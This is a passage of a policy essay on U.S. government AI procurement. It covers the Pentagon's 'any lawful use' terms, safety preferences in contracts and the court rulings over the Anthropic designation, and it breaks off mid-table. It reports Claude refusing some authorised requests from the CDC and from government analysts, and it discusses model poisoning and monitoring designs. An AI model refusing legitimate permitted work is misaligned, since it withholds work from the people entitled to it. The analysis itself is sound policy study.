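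An any-lawful-use term addresses only some of the ways a supplier could fail the military. The most alarming would be for the company to switch off or alter the model during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not do this. Once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or read the requests sent to it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it first.

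According to the court, Anthropic's usage policy for military users was a purely contractual limit that the company had no technical means of enforcing, so a breach would not stop the model from running. The policy might still matter before an operation, because a contractor's lawyers could refuse to let engineers build a function it forbids.

The model itself can also refuse requests. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service. A contract term would not have prevented those refusals, because a model trained to decline a request will decline it regardless of the contract. Testing the model on realistic tasks beforehand might have prevented them.

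OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", yet it may have more power to interrupt an operation than the supplier that did not. It says it keeps control of the filters on its Pentagon system and can update them. According to Tillipman, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". A buyer worried about interruption should care at least as much about who operates the filters as about the usage policy.

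Thayer argues more convincingly that a vendor creates a risk over time if it can withhold or alter its technology, or attach conditions to it, even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. An installed copy of Claude keeps working, but Anthropic can decline to supply the next version. A federal appeals court accepted in September that the defence secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

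However, Michael's 20-year horizon is much longer than the agreements. The one Anthropic won in July 2025 was for two years, so the Pentagon could have accepted the restrictions and renegotiated them at renewal. The horizon makes more sense for a platform that commanders will keep using long after the first contract ends.

Having several suppliers protects against more kinds of failure than a contract term does. Michael also wants several suppliers, all on identical terms. "I want all of them," he said. If two models each fail on one urgent request in 50, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on only one request in 2,500. The benefit is smaller if both run in the same cloud or refuse the same things.

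### The cost of waiting

Hegseth writes in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what the people responsible for it intend. He reasons that military AI is a race, that commercial models improve every few months, and that a force using last year's models loses an advantage. Michael said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

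The memo puts this into practice through a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth's list of possible blockers includes contracting, hiring, and the testing and certification of new systems. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* describes Congress's requirement that the Pentagon adopt a department-wide security policy for AI. The board cannot waive that requirement, but the department writes the details of the policy itself.

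Delay can be dangerous. If a new model spots incoming drones better than the old one, soldiers may die while they wait for officials to approve it. But Hegseth doesn't estimate either of the risks he compares, and he applies the same judgment to every use. Suppose a month of testing would cut a model's serious errors from two per thousand answers to one, and the model will give 100,000 answers before it is replaced. The testing would prevent about 100 errors. If the model drafts routine emails, those errors need only small corrections, and preventing them is hardly worth keeping a useful tool from thousands of people. But if it proposes targets, they are wrong entries on target lists, and a tired officer may approve some of them.

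The 30-day criterion disadvantages cautious developers less than it seems to, because the 30 days start when a model goes on public sale. A company that spends an extra three months on safety tests before release loses nothing under the rule. The rule instead puts time pressure on the government's own checks, which come after release.

Rejecting a supplier's limits also takes time. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, and that in September officials expected to finish moving classified work to other models by October. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. Officials may think one difficult migration is better than years of bargaining over exceptions,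 but by the memo's own measure of speed, the migration counts against rejecting the limits.

### More bidders

Each condition in a tender can drive some companies away. With fewer bidders, the government tends to pay more and is less able to drop a bad supplier. The Pentagon has been widening its choice of suppliers. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Hegseth's memo also requires systems with standard interfaces, so that the military can replace one component without rebuilding the rest or relying on the original contractor.

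Lower prices are the weaker half of this argument, at least for chatbots that agencies order from the GSA catalogue. Gemini and Grok already cost each agency less than a dollar there, so more competition would save little. It could save more on large military projects, and an expensive audit might be enough to keep small developers from bidding. A condition that the main companies already meet, such as giving government testers early access, would exclude few of them.

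Requiring developers to allow any lawful use is itself a condition, and the Pentagon lost a bidder over it. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the term, but Anthropic did not. Three days before the deadline, Hegseth had told Anthropic's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". When the most capable model comes with limits on its use, a government can't both buy that model and refuse all limits, and the Pentagon chose to refuse limits.

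A buyer who cared only about usefulness would judge a restriction like any other shortcoming, by how much less useful it makes the model. If the agency has no plans for the forbidden use, the loss may be close to zero. Anthropic says neither of its two restrictions affected anything the Pentagon was doing with Claude. Michael would reply that future uses have value too. That is true, but the agency then has to weigh them against what the better model can do now.

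### How much the law already covers

Leaving limits to the law works only if the law covers the uses in dispute. Michael believes it does. He told Pirate Wires that the Pentagon, the aviation regulator and other bodies already impose all kinds of restrictions, policies and safety tests. But Amodei says the law has not "caught up" with the technology.

On surveillance, Amodei has the stronger argument. The Constitution and the surveillance statutes restrict the government whatever its contracts allow, but Michael himself described the sticking point as the bulk collection of public information. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's concern that AI can combine location records, browsing histories and social ties, each harmless alone, into a detailed picture of any citizen's life. Rozenshtein points out that existing surveillance law predates software that can watch millions of people at once, so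 "lawful" now covers much more than it did. He adds that intelligence agencies might need to analyse public information to find real threats. Reasonable people disagree about how much of this analysis to allow, and Congress has not decided.

More law applies to weapons, though little of it is specific to AI. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions and avoid disproportionate harm, whether or not software is involved. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, note that rules written for military AI are missing and that the United States has opposed creating them. The Pentagon has a directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, but can rewrite it without asking Congress. In his memo, Hegseth orders officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with it. In Defense One's (2026) interpretation,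 the any-lawful-use order replaces a special, higher standard for AI with the one the department applies to force in general.

Tillipman observes that the government decides on the spot what is lawful in a particular case, and a contractor who disagrees gets a hearing months or years later.

For these two uses, leaving limits to the law means leaving many of them to the executive branch. That weakens the democratic argument, because voters cannot punish a government for a secret programme. But a vendor's restrictions would not necessarily protect voters better. Rozenshtein argues that if Anthropic keeps its restrictions, the government will get unrestricted AI from another company, and that only a statute would survive a change of supplier or president.

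### What a buyer who wanted only reliability would ask for

The arguments about democratic authority and emergencies concern restrictions on the buyer. They don't apply when a developer guards its models against theft, tests whether they can help someone make biological weapons, or stops criminals from using the public version. Developers also often make exceptions to rules that seem likely to hinder an army. By January 2026, for example, Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations. A preference based only on the protection of third parties would avoid both objections, but not the complaints about delay and lost bidders, because any audit takes time and money.

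Some of the Pentagon's fears are reasons to want strong safeguards. Michael worries that a rogue developer could "poison the model", training it to invent facts or ignore instructions. He also said he didn't want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with a model whose outputs he couldn't trust. The defences against a poisoned model are tight control over who can change it, good records of its training, and testing by people who do not work for the developer. A purchasing office that ignored these defences would be trusting the supplier without evidence.

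This buyer also cares about alignment, because a model that misreads its orders is a defective product whatever its maker's politics. Defence buyers now ask whether they can test a model, whether it will make things up in critical work and what happens when the supplier changes it after winning the contract, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026). One of Anthropic's two restrictions partly reflected such concerns, since Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet operate fully autonomous weapons reliably. Dorsey and colleagues likewise suggest treating the restriction as a product warning. A careful buyer would take the warning seriously but still want to make the final decision itself, especially as the technology improves.

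The same buyer would reject a filter that blocks authorised work and cannot be overridden, and would want to hold any monitoring records itself. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic built for national security users, came close to meeting these preferences. Its monitoring gave each request a risk score that Anthropic could not see, and it could not block anything. The two primary criteria in Hegseth's memo are fast delivery and objectivity. Such a design would get no credit under the first, and under the second it would at most get credit for the accuracy of the model's answers.

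## The case against giving governments this leverage over developers

A third group of critics would keep developers' safeguards out of government contracts altogether. Some of them want developers to be more careful, and some also dislike the any-lawful-use terms that the Pentagon demands. They object to giving officials a routine way to change a developer's safeguards, because officials can use it in either direction. Their argument has four steps:

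1. A safety preference needs an official definition of safety.
2. Whoever runs government purchasing controls that definition, and a new government can change it.
3. Developers adapt to the definition for all their customers, because the customers share one model.
4. Officials can therefore use a safety preference to weaken safeguards, or to impose political conditions, on AI that the public also uses.

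### Who defines safety

An evaluator cannot score AI on safety without a list of what counts as safe. For many other products, recognised standards bodies or federal agencies write that list, and accredited laboratories test them against it before governments buy. In *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, Royall (2025) noted that AI had guidance documents but no comparable system of laboratories and certificates. Without such a system, purchasing officials have more room to decide for themselves what "safe" means.

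A public standard would limit that discretion. Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common method for testing frontier models, that accredited outside assessors apply it, and that only the details of particular threats stay secret. A government office would still write the definition, but an administration would have to change it publicly.

The testing scheme President Trump set up in June 2026 is much less open, because its benchmark is classified. Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the order gives developers no right to challenge those assessments. If agencies began to require participation, a company could lose business over a standard it had never seen.

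Agencies don't need a general definition of safety to favor safer developers. In a tender, they might ask whether the developer encrypts its models and how quickly it reports a break-in, which leaves officials far less to interpret than asking whether the product is safe. The objection that officials would have to decide what counts as safe therefore applies mainly to broad preferences.

### What a new government can change

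American presidents have often written their priorities into federal contracts. In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt barred defence contractors from discriminating by race. Jimmy Carter used contracts to hold down wages and prices, George W. Bush required contractors to tell their workers that they could refuse to join a union, and Barack Obama required contractors to provide paid sick leave. Eyre reports in *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* that the courts upheld each of these orders that came before them.

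AI policy has changed direction quickly. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded more than a dozen AI companies to promise to test their models for weaknesses, share safety information and invest in security, according to Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025). A later White House memorandum stressed safety and trustworthiness. Mondaq's *Aligning AI Development with White House Safety and Security Standards* advised developers that a measured approach would benefit them, partly because the government was about to become one of their largest customers. By January 2026, Hegseth was telling military buyers to avoid models whose usage policies might limit lawful operations.

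The law does limit such changes. Presidents usually rely on a 1949 statute to set conditions for contractors, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1979 that these conditions need a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency. When the Biden administration required contractors' employees to have Covid vaccinations, appeals courts disagreed about whether the statute allowed it.

Public comment can also influence procurement terms. GSA's first draft of its AI terms would have stopped models from refusing government requests because of the developer's own policies, and EFF warned that companies would have to disable their guardrails to comply. By August, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026), GSA had dropped the requirement that models produce outputs for all lawful purposes, but it kept "unbiased AI" terms that EPIC considers open to political misuse.

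These checks work best in civilian purchasing, where GSA publishes its terms and invites objections. Hegseth, by contrast, changed the military's terms with one paragraph of a memo, and the agreements known as "other transactions" have no standard clauses to amend. The second step of the argument is therefore strongest for the Pentagon.

### One model, many customers

Training a frontier model is expensive, so a developer sells much the same model to everyone. If a government's purchasing conditions change how the model is trained, private customers may get the changed model too.

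Conditions can also reach developers that never sign a federal contract. A contractor has to certify that its product complies. If the AI model inside the product does not comply, the contractor could face a claim under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. Tillipman expects contractors to protect themselves by writing the government's conditions into their own agreements with developers.

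Developers can treat customers differently. Anthropic's usage policy for Claude Gov, for example, is looser than its standard one. Developers can vary written rules, filters and monitoring fairly easily, but trained behaviour is harder because they have to produce, test and maintain a second version of the model. They will do that only if the government's business is worth the expense.

Developers also resist conditions they dislike. Nextgov's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks in GSA’s draft AI procurement* (2026) reported that trade groups had asked GSA to reconsider its draft. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, said the clauses could prevent the government from using AI to fight fraud and secure its data. After technology leaders objected to a draft of Trump's June order, the White House cut the proposed period of early government access to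 new models from 90 days to 30. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business over two restrictions. Tillipman considers such departures rare, however, and says contractors usually stay and fight over the terms.

CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) warned GSA that its draft would deter responsible companies from working with the government at all. The public versions of those companies' models would keep their safeguards, but officials would have to buy from companies that had agreed to remove theirs.

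### The same clause under two administrations

Suppose a purchasing law requires AI models to meet "the government's safety standards" and lets whoever is in office set them. The administration that passes the law is worried about misuse of AI by officials as well as criminals. The next administration wins an election by promising to stop technology companies from obstructing the state, and it issues its own standards without changing the law.

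| Feature of the model or its developer | First administration | Second administration |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help make a nerve agent | Required | Required |
| Protects the model from theft | Required | Required |
| Refuses to compile profiles of citizens from public data | Required | Prohibited |
| Monitors how officials use the model | Required | Prohibited |
| Follows official guidance on political topics | Not assessed | Required |

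The second administration could defend most of this in good faith. People may die if a military model refuses an order in an emergency, so officials can reasonably regard obedience as a safety feature. When a federal appeals court upheld one of the government's exclusions of Anthropic, it accepted that the Pentagon could worry about a defence system that might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

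The two administrations agree about nerve agents and theft, which concern harm to third parties, but disagree about restrictions on the government and about political content. A law that listed the safeguards that count, and listed only those that protect third parties, would leave the second administration little to reverse. To get that stability, the first administration would have to give up its rules on surveillance and monitoring. Supporters who mainly fear abuse by the state would therefore get the least from the version of a safety preference that is hardest to abuse.

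Developers that expect a reversal may not add the safeguard at all. Suppose it costs $6 million and would bring in $2 million a year from government contracts for four years, $8 million in total. If there is an even chance that a new administration will stop rewarding it after two years, the expected gain falls to $6 million, just enough to cover the cost. If the new administration would instead penalize the developer $2 million a year for having the safeguard, and the developer could not easily remove it, the expected gain falls to $4 million, which is less than the safeguard costs.

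### Regulation by contract

Tillipman separately objects to what she calls "regulation by contract". She is concerned that contracts do too little to restrain officials, whereas the leverage argument is about officials having too much power over developers. In her view, contracts lack the public deliberation, durability and reach of statutes.

OpenAI's Pentagon agreement illustrates all three problems. The two sides negotiated it in a few days, then changed its terms on surveillance after protests from users and from employees at OpenAI and Google. Altman announced the amendments on social media. Terms that two parties can rewrite in a weekend offer the public little lasting protection. They also bind only those two parties, and Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

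Under the amendment, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman asks what happens when an analyst's broader search incidentally produces information about particular Americans. The agreement's published text doesn't define domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon could argue that the search was allowed.

A supplier that thinks an agency has broken an ordinary federal contract typically has to keep working and seek compensation afterwards. Agreements known as "other transactions" fall outside the statute that governs those disputes, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. It may be able to end the agreement, but by then the agency has used the model in the way the supplier objected to. A supplier the military depends on may not be able to end the agreement at all. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration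 would have used government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an international perspective. Binding treaties cover nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research, but companies and officials are deciding the limits on AI surveillance and targeting in contract negotiations.

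The complaint that remedies come too late applies to clauses that restrict what a government does with a model. It is much weaker against a test that developers must pass before they win a contract, because the agency can withhold the award. Reach is still limited in both cases, since a developer that does not want the contract can ignore the test. Tillipman also thinks contracts work far better on suppliers than on the state, and describes them as "highly effective at conscripting the market".

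### The burden on small developers

Safety conditions may also help the largest companies. Eyre warns that federal AI contracts can entrench dominant suppliers in a market where three companies lead in cloud computing and one, Nvidia, designs most of the advanced chips. An audit costs about the same for bidders of any size. A $1 million audit would take 0.1 percent of annual revenue from a company that earns $1 billion and 10 percent from one that earns $10 million. Large companies also already have lawyers and compliance staff, and may help write the standard. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, cited the burden of compliance in its objections to GSA's draft.

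One answer is to exempt small firms, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes to do with spending and revenue thresholds. Another is to base audits on risk rather than size, as CSET recommends.

Exempting small bidders from a safety audit is simple when safety is a condition of eligibility, because they just skip the test. When safety is a scored criterion, the agency still has to give an unaudited bidder some mark. A zero would make the exemption worthless, and full marks would favour the company that officials know least about. The agency could instead pay for the audit, which would remove the disadvantage without making officials guess a score.

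A company's size is also a poor guide to how dangerous its AI is. A ten-person company can take an open model, remove its refusals and sell the result to a police force. For high-stakes uses, CSET's approach is therefore safer than a blanket exemption.

The competition objection matters less for frontier developers than for the smaller companies that build products on their models. Anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can afford an audit. The smaller companies could rely partly on the developer's audit and pay only to have their own additions checked. Eyre himself recommends attaching several new conditions to government contracts, including a ban on the fees cloud companies charge customers for moving their data elsewhere.

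### Leverage that already exists

Supporters of a safety preference can reply that governments have this leverage whether or not they adopt one. Hegseth demanded any-lawful-use terms without relying on a safety preference. Another presidential memorandum from June 2026 directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies whose pattern of conduct conflicts with the administration's AI policies. It also covers companies that work only as subcontractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) concludes that agencies may now be able to use FASCSA against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. If a future administration can do all this without a safety preference, a careful administration protects nobody by declining to adopt one.

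This reply is largely right, but a safety preference can still make a later administration's work easier. In the example above, the second administration inherited a law that developers had already accepted. With a safety preference, a later administration would also inherit testing staff, detailed records of each company's safeguards and suppliers used to adjusting their models on request. Building all of that from nothing would take time and give opponents a chance to fight it. Tillipman notes that federal risk frameworks tend to outlast the administrations that create them.

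Supporting a preference also limits the objections someone can make to other contract conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants contracts to depend on safety testing, yet it warned that GSA's any-lawful-use draft posed grave risks. The two positions are consistent, but ARI has to base its objection on what the draft requires, since it cannot argue that governments should never use contracts to change how models behave.

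The additional leverage comes mostly from broad wording and discretion over who passes. A hostile future government would gain a good deal of new leverage from an open-ended power to set "safety standards", but almost none from a rule that developers must protect their models from theft, with a published test.

### Declining to buy and punishing a seller

A government can generally choose what to buy and from whom, but the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars it from using contracts to punish a company for its opinions. Three Supreme Court cases show roughly where that limit lies, although none involved technology or a bid for a new contract.

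In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from retaliation for speech on matters of public concern. The commissioners of a Kansas county had ended a rubbish collector's contract, allegedly because he had publicly criticised them. A contractor must first show that such speech motivated the decision. The government can then defend itself by showing that it would have ended the contract anyway, and judges give weight to its reasonable interests as a customer. The court expressly left open whether companies bidding for new contracts have the same protection.

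In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court limited what a government may demand in return for its money. Congress had barred recipients of grants for fighting HIV from spending the money on promoting prostitution, and had also required them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Nobody challenged the restriction on spending, but the court struck down the policy requirement by six votes to two. The majority held that a government may define the programme it is paying for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it.

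Under that distinction, an agency could probably require the model it buys to refuse to help with biological weapons, but it would probably be unlawful to require the developer to declare support for the government's AI policy. Requirements that apply to the whole company fall somewhere between the two. A rule about how a developer guards its models concerns conduct, whereas a rule about which dangers its published safety framework must acknowledge comes closer to dictating opinions. The majority admitted that the line is "hardly clear". Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the required policy was just a way of choosing suitable partners, and that an organization that disliked it could turn down the money.

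In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered government pressure applied through other companies. According to the NRA, a gun-rights group, New York's financial regulator told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. It said that an offer of leniency could be as coercive as a threat. The regulator was free to criticise the NRA as forcefully as she liked, but not to use her powers to make others punish it.

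Under that rule, a defence secretary could call a developer reckless and buy from its competitor. Telling the developer's cloud provider to drop it because of its public statements would be much harder to defend. Cases are more difficult when the company has both criticised the government and refused its terms, and two courts disagreed about Anthropic in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism, while the federal appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon had excluded it for rejecting an essential contract term.

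Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, suggests that the Pentagon's original demand may also have been unconstitutional. He relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not force a web designer to create messages she disagreed with. If training a model likewise counts as speech, the argument could also threaten safety conditions, because a government that requires new refusals is telling a developer what its model should say. But a buyer's specification is easier to justify than Colorado's law, since the developer can decline the sale.

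Retaliation is harder for a bidder to prove when the government has defined safety vaguely. Under *Umbehr*, officials can defend a decision by proving that they had another reason for it, and they could easily cite a low mark against a vague safety standard. If the tender lists which safeguards count and how evaluators will test them, a company that passed every test and still lost on safety can use its results as evidence in court.

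## What the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows

Two federal courts disagree about whether the government punished Anthropic for its opinions or simply rejected its terms. The dispute is about the Pentagon's attempt to remove restrictions Anthropic had set, and the legal powers the Pentagon used when Anthropic refused. The Pentagon had no preference for developers with stronger safety standards, so neither court considered one.

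### From agreement to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon started using Claude Gov in March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model picks a target and launches a strike by itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials did not regard these bans as a security risk at the time. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August, Anthropic made a deal with the General Services Administration to offer Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts.

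The dispute began when the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil portal. According to Anthropic's later account in court, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

From December to early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses. Much of Amodei's case was technical. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and Anthropic feared that a surveillance tool might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic also said that dropping the bans would "contradict our deeply held values". The Pentagon could have tested the claim about reliability, and a better model might later have made it obsolete, but neither tests nor a better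 model could have resolved a disagreement about values.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the bans. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both dangerous to national security and essential to it. On 26 February Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

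### The designations

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. At 5:14 p.m., Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it, according to the copy of his statement attached to Anthropic's court petition (Anthropic, 2026). Read literally, this would have barred an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude even for unrelated work, such as answering questions about staff holidays.

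The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed his determinations the next day. On 4 March Anthropic received notices under two statutes, FASCSA and section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

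Civilian agencies had already started to comply. State Department staff were told in an internal message to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor. Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal issued stop-work orders. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. The company forecast that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Judge Rita Lin blocked most of the measures on 26 March, so the forecast was never tested.

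Anthropic had sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under FASCSA go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, while the rest of the case belonged in a trial court. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict.

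The government kept talking to Anthropic after designating it. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Claude Mythos. According to news reports that Lin later cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that on 3 June the Pentagon reconsidered the FASCSA designation and reaffirmed it.

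### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin decided the California case on 27 August. She reviewed Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation together, and ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything.

The central question in the retaliation claim was whether Anthropic's public statements had substantially motivated the government's response. Lin relied largely on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused the company of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "arrogance". Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable" problem to an unacceptable threat, partly because it was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public.

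The government argued that it would have reacted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded. The Pentagon had used the product under the restrictions for two years and praised it. Its lawyers had told her that they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, signing would not have removed the risk, and the refusal to sign could not fully explain the designation.

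The government has a reasonable answer to the point about the two years. It was planning to use Claude much more widely, and a restriction that seems tolerable in a small deployment can matter more in a large one. That explains why the government wanted new terms, but it does little to explain a ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and military contractors.

Lin held that the government had gone beyond the role of a customer by trying to control whom its contractors dealt with, and that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient test for a government acting as a customer. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

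She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing by damaging the company's reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first letting it respond. A hearing might have changed the outcome. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and the company could have explained that it has no access to an installed model, which the government no longer disputes.

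Lin focused on the word "adversary" in Section 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence, terrorists and "other hostile elements". An American company that openly states its contract terms does not fit that description. The statute also requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and Lin saw no record that officials had considered any.

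Her ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to buy Claude. She called the department "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. The court reviewed only the FASCSA designation. That statute is worded differently and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation, so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works.

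Katsas's interpretation has three steps:

1. To "manipulate" a product can simply mean to "arrange, operate, or control" it, with no bad motive.
2. Anthropic controls Claude's design when it trains the model to decline certain tasks.
3. When Claude declines a task, it denies the user a function.

On this view, the statute's "risk" had already occurred. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas calling the manipulation a "certainty". Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that he had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but said the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

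The next question was whether Hegseth could reasonably consider the risk serious. Katsas's opinion cites times when Claude refused requests from government users. Those requests involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Katsas also pointed to the dispute over an overseas military operation, which he said had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

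None of this shows that Anthropic had trained its two bans into Claude Gov, and Lin found that they existed only in the contract. Katsas inferred that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk. By then, the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with an installed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court considered it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

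The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, which reduces the danger but cannot eliminate it. Suppose a new model wrongly refuses one in 5,000 requests of a certain kind, and testers try 1,000 of them. The chance that they see no refusals is 0.9998 to the power of 1,000, or about 82 percent. Katsas could therefore reasonably think that testing leaves some uncertainty, but the same uncertainty applies to every supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model.

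Katsas rejected the free-speech claim because he thought the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept an essential contract term. According to National Law Review, he noted that the department had not retaliated during the company's years of advocacy and had kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI.

FASCSA, like section 3252, requires the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Katsas also accepted this finding. He thought Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of each system that used Claude. Anthropic did not get a hearing beforehand, but FASCSA lets an agency act first in an urgent case, and the court held that the Pentagon had given the company a fair chance to object afterwards.

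### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had taken the word "manipulate" out of context. When a statute lists specific acts and ends with a general phrase, courts often read the phrase as covering only acts of the same kind. "Otherwise manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she would have limited it to subversive or deceptive manipulation. She wrote that Congress passed FASCSA to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, which are different from an American company telling its customer what its product will not do.

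She also said that under the ruling, a contractor whose terms displease an official can "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Lawyers who advise contractors share some of her concern. National Law Review points out that an online software company can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and so could "deny" the government a function. A company that updates its apps could likewise "manipulate" them. An agency would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security, so a company is unlikely to be designated because it can cut off customers over unpaid bills. But after this ruling, the main protection is the official's own judgment of what is necessary.

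Katsas's definition of manipulation also covers safeguards that protect the public. His opinion gives an example of the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which is that it stops Claude from helping to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A secretary is unlikely to object to that restriction, but the statute as Katsas reads it does not distinguish refusals that protect third parties from those that restrict the buyer.

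### Where the two rulings conflict

| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
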